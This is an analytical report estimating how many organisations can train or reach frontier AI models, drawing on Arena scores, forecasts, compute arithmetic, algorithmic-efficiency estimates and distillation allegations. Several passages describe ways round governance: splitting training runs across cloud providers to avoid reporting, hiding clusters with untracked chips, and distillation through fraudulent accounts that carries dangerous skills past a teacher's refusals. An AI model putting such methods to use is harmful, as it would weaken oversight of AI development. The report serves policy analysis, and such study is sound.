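In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra judged GPT-4 to be significantly ahead of every other model. A year later, in their working paper, they counted 14 companies with models that scored above the original GPT-4, and by November 2024 they counted 16 laboratories. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, the numbers-equivalent in Du's series rose only from 2.2 to 3.8. Du's market shares are rough, but no plausible correction would raise that figure to 14. Most of the laboratories that had passed GPT-4 had few customers compared with OpenAI.

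Even the count of 16 included only developers. Several of them had published their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could run a model better than the original GPT-4.

A moving-frontier count for the same month is much smaller. OpenAI led in November 2024 with 1,340 points, followed by Google with 1,303, xAI with 1,290 and Anthropic with 1,286. Anthropic's model was 54 points behind OpenAI's, so it should have lost 57.7 per cent of their contests. Counting every developer within 54 points of the leader gives four. The original GPT-4 had 1,186 points and should have lost to the leader about 71 per cent of the time.

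By March 2026 the moving-frontier count had grown as well. Stanford HAI lists Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494, OpenAI at 1,481 and Alibaba at 1,449. Two other Chinese models, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview and Z.ai's GLM-5, scored 1,464 and 1,454. At least seven developers were therefore within 54 points of the top score, so a moving-frontier count won't necessarily stay small.

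People who vote on everyday answers may no longer see much difference between strong models, which would push the scores together. Harder tests show larger gaps. In October 2026, according to FutureSearch, the top five entries on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a range of difficult tests, scored between 54 and 58. A leading open-weight model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46, and the best model from the start-up Thinking Machines scored 26. Counting laboratories within 4 points of the top score gives at most a few, since one laboratory can have several entries. Widening the distance to 12 points adds Xiaomi and perhaps several others. A moving-frontier count is therefore meaningless without the distance and the test used.

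The fixed bar has to be a particular model, scored together with its rivals, because the same number of points can represent different levels of capability in different versions of the Arena data. GPT-4 had a score of 1,186 in Korinek and Vipra's version, while OpenAI's leading model of early 2023 has 1,322 in Stanford HAI's. All eight developers in Stanford HAI's chart had passed that model's score by March 2026, although Meta, the lowest, had done so by only 13 points.

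Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, spread even faster. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) describes OpenAI's o1 as the only one at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, nearly every major laboratory had one, and the price of o1-level performance had fallen 128-fold. Yet the report still lists only three developers in the lead at that point. In one place they are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in another they are OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which suggests how small the differences at the top can be.

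### A forecast of six laboratories

Forecasters have tried to predict such a count directly. In May 2023, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred asked Metaculus users *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (2023). By late 2025, 67 people had made forecasts, and their combined estimate was six. A companion question, Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), lists the range around that estimate as 4.64 to 8.06.

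Manifold, a prediction market that copied the companion question, listed the frontier laboratories as of 28 April 2023 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would be among those to join the list with about ten times as much training compute. The definition of a frontier laboratory evidently depended at least partly on the size of training runs. It included Microsoft, although Microsoft's AI products ran mostly on OpenAI's models.

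Related questions suggest that the bar for a "frontier" lab was fairly low. Metaculus resolved *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) as Yes on 6 September 2023, the same month in which Vipra and Korinek described GPT-4 as clearly ahead of everything else. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved Yes in May 2024. If these questions used the same definition, a laboratory with a large training run could count as "frontier" even if its model was well short of the best.

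The question about the number of laboratories was due to resolve on 31 December 2025. Whether six was a good forecast depends heavily on which laboratories count. Artificial Analysis saw three leaders then, below the forecasters' range. But it also described frontier capabilities as concentrated around seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax in China. Seven is comfortably within the range, but counting everyone who had passed the original GPT-4 would have given at least 16, far above it. The forecasters' six is best understood as an estimate of the number of laboratories at a moving frontier, and it would be a mistake to use it as the number of actors with a particular dangerous capability.

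### Errors in capability counts

Capability counts can also be wrong, because they rely on publicly known models and laboratories often have better ones in-house. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic. Globaia explains that METR found a steeper trend in capability than Anthropic had reported with one of its released models, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased ones. If a laboratory outside the usual list has a hidden model that passes the fixed bar, the fixed-bar count is too low. The moving-frontier count is too high when the leader has a hidden model better than its public ones, because the true frontier is then higher than it looks and some developers who seem close to it are not.

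Testers can also underestimate a model if they use poor scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it search, use tools and check its work. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports on a tournament in late 2025 in which AI systems answered forecasting questions. The five best systems with scaffolding beat the same models without it by 5 to 11 points per question. Models alone were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good scaffolding was equivalent to around nine months of progress. The gain may differ on other tasks, but if it were similar for cyberattacks, a skilled group with a nine-month-old model would match an unskilled group with the newest one, and a count based on tests without scaffolding would miss the skilled group.

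Developers' own reporting is incomplete on the capabilities that matter most. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that laboratories have an incentive not to publish high scores on tests of cyberattack skill, because they would attract scrutiny. On popular programming tests, laboratories have an incentive to publish high scores. Some laboratories optimise their models for one such test, SWE-bench Verified, and some employees have the job of raising scores on it.

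This kind of tuning can wrongly put a developer on the list. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Developers who test many variants and publish only the best score benefit from luck. If 27 variants were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. In March 2026, only 22 points separated the top four developers. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's contests, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Training on this data improves a model's Arena ranking, which probably made some open-weight developers look further behind than they were.

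The tests contain mistakes. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used tests that found 2 to 42 per cent of questions were invalid, depending on the test. An error of a few points matters a good deal when several developers score close to the threshold, as Meta did in the 2026 Arena data, but hardly matters for a developer far above it.

Hidden models and weak testing mostly make a fixed-bar count too low, and tuning mostly makes it too high, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Analysts can reduce them by choosing a test close to the harm in question, having outsiders run it with good scaffolding, and giving a range that shows how many actors fall just above or below the bar. The count of 16 is based on popularity with chatbot users, which is a poor guide to skill at breaking into networks. It shows how quickly followers can pass a fixed level, but counting actors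 with a dangerous capability requires a separate bar for that capability.

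## Who has enough compute to train a frontier model

Counting actors by test results leaves out any whose models have not been tested. To estimate who could train a frontier model next year, an analyst has to start from what training requires. Of these requirements, outsiders can measure compute best, because chipmakers report their sales and large data centres are hard to hide.

### The count as a formula

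The number of actors with enough compute at time t is:

N(t) = number of actors with Cᵢ(t) ≥ C*(t)

Cᵢ(t) is the usable compute of actor i, meaning the operations that actor could put into one training run. C*(t) is the number of operations a run needs to reach a chosen level of capability. The level stays fixed, so this is a fixed-bar count, but the requirement falls as developers find more efficient ways to train:

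C*(t) = C*(0) ÷ gᵗ

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year's time. The number of actors able to train it can therefore rise even if nobody buys another chip.

Usable compute is a product:

Cᵢ = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of their advertised speed that the chips reach in practice. Take an actor with 0.1 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, which is 20,000. At 10^15 operations a second each and 40 per cent utilisation, these chips perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days:

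20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25

A run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips for the same 90 days. Epoch AI put the 2023 price of an H100, including its share of the servers and networking, at 24,000 to 48,000 dollars, so 32,000 of them would have cost between 0.8 and 1.5 billion dollars.

The result is rough. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers, and utilisation in Epoch AI's historical data ranges from 20 to 60 per cent. An actor with 20,000 chips could therefore perform between 3 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, which ranges from well below 10^26 to well above it. The actor could also train for longer. Epoch AI takes 100 days as typical of recent large runs and about nine months as the longest that makes economic sense.

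### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. New chips take time to install, so Epoch AI assumed that 12 to 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 per cent of the running total. Epoch AI's first guess for the laboratories inside Google and Meta was another 15 per cent.

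Google's and Meta's frontier AI compute is hard to estimate because both companies own far more chips than their laboratories use. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that pay for Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind shares the other half with internal services such as recommender systems. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but it also needs chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Outside analysts thought about half of Meta's compute went to frontier AI in mid-2025, and Meta then shifted its priorities towards it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, rent nearly all their compute.

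Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives newer estimates for the same date, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

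The medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the operating total if chips take one quarter to install and 51 per cent if they take two. The share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be less than half.

These figures cover research, training and inference, so a laboratory can't put its whole fleet into one training run. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. In 2024, most of the R&D share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If both proportions are typical, less than a quarter of a fleet goes to final runs. All five laboratories would still have enough for 10^26 operations, since even a tenth of SpaceXAI's fleet is about 62,000 H100-equivalents.

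There are other candidates besides the five. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the choice of these five largely reflects how far its researchers had got, and they know the American industry best. The data does not yet include leading Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI also knows little about the in-house frontier work at Microsoft and Amazon, which could have a great deal of compute.

Assuming the shorter installation delay, about 10 million operating H100-equivalents remained outside the five laboratories. At 32,000 per run, they could have supported about 300 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations. This is a loose upper bound, because many of those chips were being used for recommender systems, video generation or answering customers' requests, and many were in clusters too small for such a run.

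The ceiling is moving, but it is not obvious in which direction. World compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, an actor with a constant 0.1 per cent share would go from 6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 operations per 90-day run within a year. But the leaders are buying compute faster than everyone else. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with 20 per cent of the world's compute grow a third faster than the total, they will have about 80 per cent within five years, leaving smaller actors to compete for the rest.

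### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Developers usually keep their models' training compute secret, so estimates of C* have relied on outsiders' reconstructions. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

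Outsiders could easily have overestimated Anthropic's training compute. When a developer publishes too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI often infers it from the model's test scores. In trials on models whose compute was known, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also tends to overestimate compute for developers with unusually efficient methods, because their models score higher than others trained with the same compute. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which it labels speculative and bases partly on the likely size of earlier Claude models. Kaplan's disclosure doesn't cover that model, but the estimate looks high because later, better models needed less compute.

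The disclosure lowers the C* used to count actors. Those 32,000 H100-equivalents are less than 3 per cent of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Many cloud companies, large technology firms and governments could assemble 32,000.

They would not have Anthropic's methods, however. The formula treats C* as the same for everyone, but an actor whose methods are d years behind the best needs more:

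C*ᵢ = C* × gᵈ

With g at 6, an actor half a year behind needs about 2.4 × 10^26 operations to match a model that took Anthropic 10^26, and an actor a full year behind needs 6 × 10^26. To finish training in 90 days, the first would need 79,000 H100-equivalents and the second 193,000, compared with 32,000 for Anthropic. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges that the company can't see their data. If he is right, even the other leading laboratories need more compute than Anthropic to train an equivalent model.

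Counts based on compute can therefore be too low or too high. A list of models trained with more than 10^26 operations leaves out some of the best models in the world, and a list of organisations with 32,000 chips includes many that could not use them to produce such a model.

Kaplan's "most" also allows for exceptions among the strongest models. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 may have taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that methods Anthropic developed later could cut this roughly threefold, so a developer with those methods would still need about 10^26 to reproduce it. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov's earlier estimate for some Claude Opus models turned out to be too high. But C* does depend on the capability level the analyst chooses. If a dangerous capability appears only in the strongest models, the requirement could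 be several times higher than for a typical frontier model.

### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers have measured g by calculating how much less compute it takes to match an old result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the baseline. By 2019, developers could match its accuracy with 1/44 of the operations, which corresponds to a g of about 1.7, or a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.

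Language models seem to have improved faster. When Epoch AI made its projections in May 2025, existing estimates ranged from 1.8 to 5.3. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of about 6. They first put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. Then they looked at families of models that one developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Within such a family, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

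capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods. On average, k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the yearly gain by the slope shows how much compute the better methods replace:

g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

k is the weakest part of the estimate. Individual model families give values for g of 4, 5 and 20, with a full range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues trust the estimate of 20 least because they could not explain why the newest Llama family gave such a different slope. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

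This uncertainty greatly affects the count. The table starts with a model that takes 32,000 H100-equivalents 90 days to train and shows how many H100-equivalents it would take to reach the same capability later.

| Value of g | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (Hernandez and Brown) | 19,000 | 11,000 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues, most capable models) | 5,400 | 890 |
| 9 (Ho and colleagues, best methods) | 3,600 | 400 |

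Only a large company or a government is likely to own 11,000 such chips, but a well-funded start-up or a university consortium might own 400.

Over longer periods, the estimates differ so much that the formula is of little use by itself. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. If g had been 1.7 since GPT-4's release in March 2023, matching it in December 2026 would take 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or about 920 H100-equivalents running for 90 days. If g had been 6, eight H100-equivalents would be enough for the same 90 days.

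Eight is probably too few. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, but they didn't have enough data to test this. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little, or even do harm, in small runs and help much only in large ones. In his invented example, splitting a model into specialised parts, only a few of which process each token, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Actors with few chips would then benefit less from new methods than g implies, and the requirement would fall more slowly as it approached their scale.

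New methods also have to reach other actors before they lower those actors' compute requirements. Ho and colleagues' g describes the frontier, where developers may keep an improvement to themselves for months. Followers can shorten the delay by imitating finished models, but for someone who relies only on published research, the requirement may fall in steps, whenever a good method leaks or a developer describes one.

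Even so, Kaplan's disclosure makes a very low g hard to believe. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year, of which better methods alone would have provided about 0.3. McCandlish likewise attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. For large training runs, 3 to 10 seems a reasonable working range for g, with lower values for small runs.

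### Forecasts of models above a threshold

The projections of model numbers by Kumar and Manning and by Epoch AI also cover 2026, so this year's evidence can test them.

Kumar and Manning start from the total compute used for AI, which they assume grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3. They allot 40 per cent of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. Then they divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023, with the largest run taking between 5 and 50 per cent of it. They draw models at random until they have used up the allotment for each size range, and repeat this 1,000 times. The table shows the medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

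| By the end of | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI starts from the largest training run instead. It projects how much developers will spend on hardware for that run, how many operations a dollar will buy and how long the run will last. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and needs a cluster worth 200 billion dollars by 2030. Epoch AI also projects that the number of notable models released each year will grow by 18 per cent annually, and it draws a size for each model from the historical distribution. This gives about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, gives about 10 by 2027, and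 an aggressive one gives about 80.

The two projections have similar medians for the end of 2026, at 24 and 30, but differ widely for the end of 2027, at 47 and 80. Their agreement for 2026 is less reassuring than agreement between independent projections would be, because both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models and share its gaps.

Both projections count models rather than actors. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 public models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train. Only 12 organisations developed them, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models. The other developers are Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Inflection had already lost most of the staff who could train another such model. It would be a mistake to estimate the number of future developers by dividing a forecast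 of models by 2.75, the average per developer in this list, because the same companies may simply release more models.

Kumar and Manning make an assumption about the largest run's share of the year's training compute, and that share limits how many developers can train at the same scale. The limit is two developers if the run takes half of the compute, and twenty if it takes 5 per cent.

Early evidence fits Kumar and Manning's forecast for the lower threshold. Their median rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, which implies about 34 by the middle of 2025. Epoch AI had found 33 by then, and could not rule out 22 others.

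The forecasts for the higher threshold are more doubtful. Only two models in the mid-2025 list had a numerical estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate is now questionable. Developers would have had to add more than twenty in a year and a half to reach the median forecasts of 24 to 30 by the end of 2026. Anthropic, which released many frontier models in that period, says most of its 2026 models stayed below the threshold. The medians therefore look too high, and a count nearer the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval, or Epoch AI's conservative estimate of 10, is more plausible. But other developers have not published comparable figures, and less efficient ones may have crossed the threshold more often.

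Both projections could be right about compute and still mislead about capability. Epoch AI left algorithmic progress out of its model because there was too little evidence about how such progress affects investment. Anthropic used to describe 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### Staff, data and failed experiments

Meta's recent history suggests that chips alone are not enough. At the end of 2025, its frontier laboratory used about a million H100-equivalents, enough for about thirty simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations. Yet in March 2026, Meta's best model scored lowest among the eight developers in Stanford HAI's Arena data. Meta's management evidently thought that staffing was part of the problem, since Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025. Several Chinese laboratories,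 by contrast, compete with the leaders in capability even though the five American laboratories probably have the most compute.

Experiments are the largest use of compute that C* leaves out. A developer has to test many methods at a small scale before committing to a large run, and most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into this work rather than the models it released. If experiments take more than half of a developer's research compute, it needs more than twice C* to produce one finished model. Followers can skip some experiments because they know which approaches have worked, but they still have to get those approaches working on their own hardware.

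An actor would need to budget for more than chips. Compute probably accounted for about 70 per cent of Anthropic's expenses in 2025. Of about 9.7 billion dollars in total, Epoch AI attributes 4.1 billion to research and development compute and 2.7 billion to inference, which leaves 2.9 billion for everything else, including staff. These figures are approximate because they come from press reports of company projections.

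Data currently seems less likely than compute to keep anyone from training a frontier model. The supply of public text is finite, but Epoch AI considered it unlikely to limit the growth of training before 2030, partly because developers are getting better at training on text that models produce. Companies with large private collections of data may have an advantage that estimates of compute don't measure.

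Epoch AI named seven developers that it knew to have enough hardware for large-scale training in 2025: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Adding Anthropic makes eight. The list of 12 developers with models above 10^25 operations adds a few more, and some organisations have joined them since. The ceiling of 300 was based on the assumption that anyone with enough chips would also have the staff and the methods, which is far from true. A sensible estimate is that 8 to 20 organisations could train a model close to the frontier from scratch in December 2026, but the upper end is largely a judgement about how far behind the less well-known developers' methods are.

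### Scattered sites and untracked chips

This estimate assumes that training takes place in large clusters whose owners outsiders can identify. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines two alternatives. In distributed training, one organisation runs a single training job across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many volunteers or companies contribute chips over the internet, and nobody controls the whole run.

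Both rely on data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data and the sites periodically combine their results. The copies used to need constant, very fast communication. Newer methods reduce this traffic by a factor of up to about 500, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-1 at sites on several continents, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

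Distributed training mostly helps actors who are already on the list, because it lets them keep growing when no single site can get enough electricity. It could add to the list an actor who owns several medium-sized clusters but no large one. It also makes it easier to evade reporting requirements, because a developer could split a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees a job large enough to report. A provider would have trouble noticing this without information from the others.

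Decentralised training was still far from the frontier in mid-2025. The largest models from such projects had about 10 billion parameters and did worse on tests than conventionally trained models of the same size. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Kryś and colleagues expect the big companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any useful method these projects invent. They see more promise for decentralised networks in the later stages of training, which need less communication. This could matter for groups that start from an open model.

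It is also unclear whether a decentralised network would count as an actor. If an organisation coordinates the work, that organisation is the actor, and a court or government can stop it. A network in which nobody decides alone doesn't meet the definition, yet it could still produce a dangerous model. No training project had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, so for now this gap in the definition doesn't change the count.

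Untracked chips are a more immediate problem. Epoch AI's world total comes from sales, so it includes chips that are later smuggled or resold, but analysts may attribute those chips to the wrong owner or to nobody. Suppose analysts lost track of 1 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents. Six actors who split those 200,000 chips evenly could each complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, but if a thousand buyers had 200 each, none could come near that level.

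A hidden cluster would also need power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, a cluster of 32,000 would draw about 35 megawatts, and older chips would need more for the same compute. That is a substantial industrial site, though small compared with the largest AI data centres. A government could probably hide such a site from the public more easily than a company could.

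Covert AI projects become easier to hide as the compute needed for training falls. In the discussion that backslashN started, the user 2001zhaozhao concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that covert projects are easier than Plan A, a proposal for a monitored pause in AI development, assumes. A buyer with 200 untracked chips can perform about 6 × 10^23 operations in 90 days. If g stayed at 6 down to that scale, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would come within this buyer's reach in a little under three years. If g were 1.7, it would take almost ten.

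## Distillation and other ways of catching up

Followers need fewer experiments because they know which approaches have worked. If the leader sells access to its model, a follower can also query it and train on the answers. The compute formula doesn't include this second advantage, so a count based on it may leave out developers who could catch up with far fewer chips.

### Training on another model's answers

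In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The follower collects prompts, such as programming tasks, that exercise the skills it wants. The teacher answers them, preferably with its reasoning written out, and the follower discards answers that fail a check. The student then trains on the remaining answers until it gives a high probability to the teacher's text. The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes, and those scores then guide the student's reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude in both ways.

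The original form of the technique uses more than the teacher's text. Before a language model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With p_T(v) and p_S(v) for the probabilities that teacher and student give to token v, the student learns by minimising this sum over the whole vocabulary:

L = −Σ p_T(v) × ln p_S(v)

A student trained only on the teacher's text minimises −ln p_S(y), where y is the token the teacher happened to pick. Suppose a teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90 per cent of the time and "Sydney" 6 per cent. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities learns both figures from one example, while a student trained on text sees only "Canberra" and would need many samples of the same sentence to learn how likely "Sydney" was. Averaged over enough samples, the two losses are equal, so text gives the same training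 signal with more noise, and a follower can compensate by training on more text.

A closed service generally returns only text. Some services have shown the probabilities of a few top tokens, but developers keep the full list, and often the full reasoning, to themselves. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), therefore considers "distillation" an inaccurate word for what outsiders do with closed models. Anyone who holds open weights, however, can see every probability. If a follower learns from a closed model and then publishes the new model's weights, later followers can learn from that model with full access to its outputs, and nobody can withdraw it.

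### How much of the teacher's ability carries over

DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. It used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in all. Because the examples were a fixed set of written text, this fits training on text better than training on probabilities, which is how Ho's notes class it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics olympiad qualifier (AIME), easier competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

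| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The largest student kept about 80 per cent of the teacher's margin above that score, and the smallest kept 19 per cent. Even the smallest did well on MATH. The table has no scores from before the distillation, so it shows how close the students came to the teacher but not how much they improved.

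Ho estimates the gain by asking how much pretraining a model would need to score as well without a teacher. It would need several times as much for GPQA and roughly hundreds of times as much for MATH ("multiple orders of magnitude"). This difference suggests that distillation can improve a narrow skill much more than general ability. The evidence on general ability is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method, so sixfold is an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models that taught them, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range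 of skills.

The distillation step itself is very cheap. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, in one pass, takes about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, which a single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could do in 22 days. Those tokens would cost 60,000 dollars at the 15 dollars per million that Moonshot AI charges for K3's output. A university department could afford that. But Alibaba had already paid for the pretraining, and a follower who starts from published weights is adding skills to somebody else's model.

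Imitation also has limits that more examples don't remove. Small student models lose the most, and Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models are often worse at recalling facts, and some do better on popular tests than in general use. Reasoning that works in many settings usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so the follower still has to build the software for that and pay for the runs.

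Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation could help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. The student had picked up general reasoning that it could apply anywhere, but not the teacher's safeguards. If this holds generally, a leading developer can't keep a dangerous skill from its imitators just by having its model refuse questions about it. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the finding and says only that the gain was significant.

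### The allegations of 2026

In a memo sent to the US House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by ..." (The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*). According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek's R1 came out. Press accounts of the memo give no figure for the scale of the alleged free-riding.

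Eleven days later Anthropic did publish volumes. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. They had concentrated on programming, the use of software tools and reasoning. In June Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Its September report covered seven Chinese developers and much larger volumes, of which these are the main ones:

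| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

An exchange is not the same as a training example. Z.ai mostly used its requests to have Claude clean up reasoning that Z.ai had already collected, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. Still, the volumes are large compared with what distillation needs. Ho estimates 100 billion tokens for MiniMax, assuming 10,000 tokens for each of 10 million exchanges, which is 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

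The American government largely took the companies' side. In a joint advisory from September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese developers and call distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". But the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, well after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The agencies also allege that Moonshot AI trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, though in the ten days of Moonshot AI's relayed traffic that Anthropic describes, nearly all the requests went to its Opus models.

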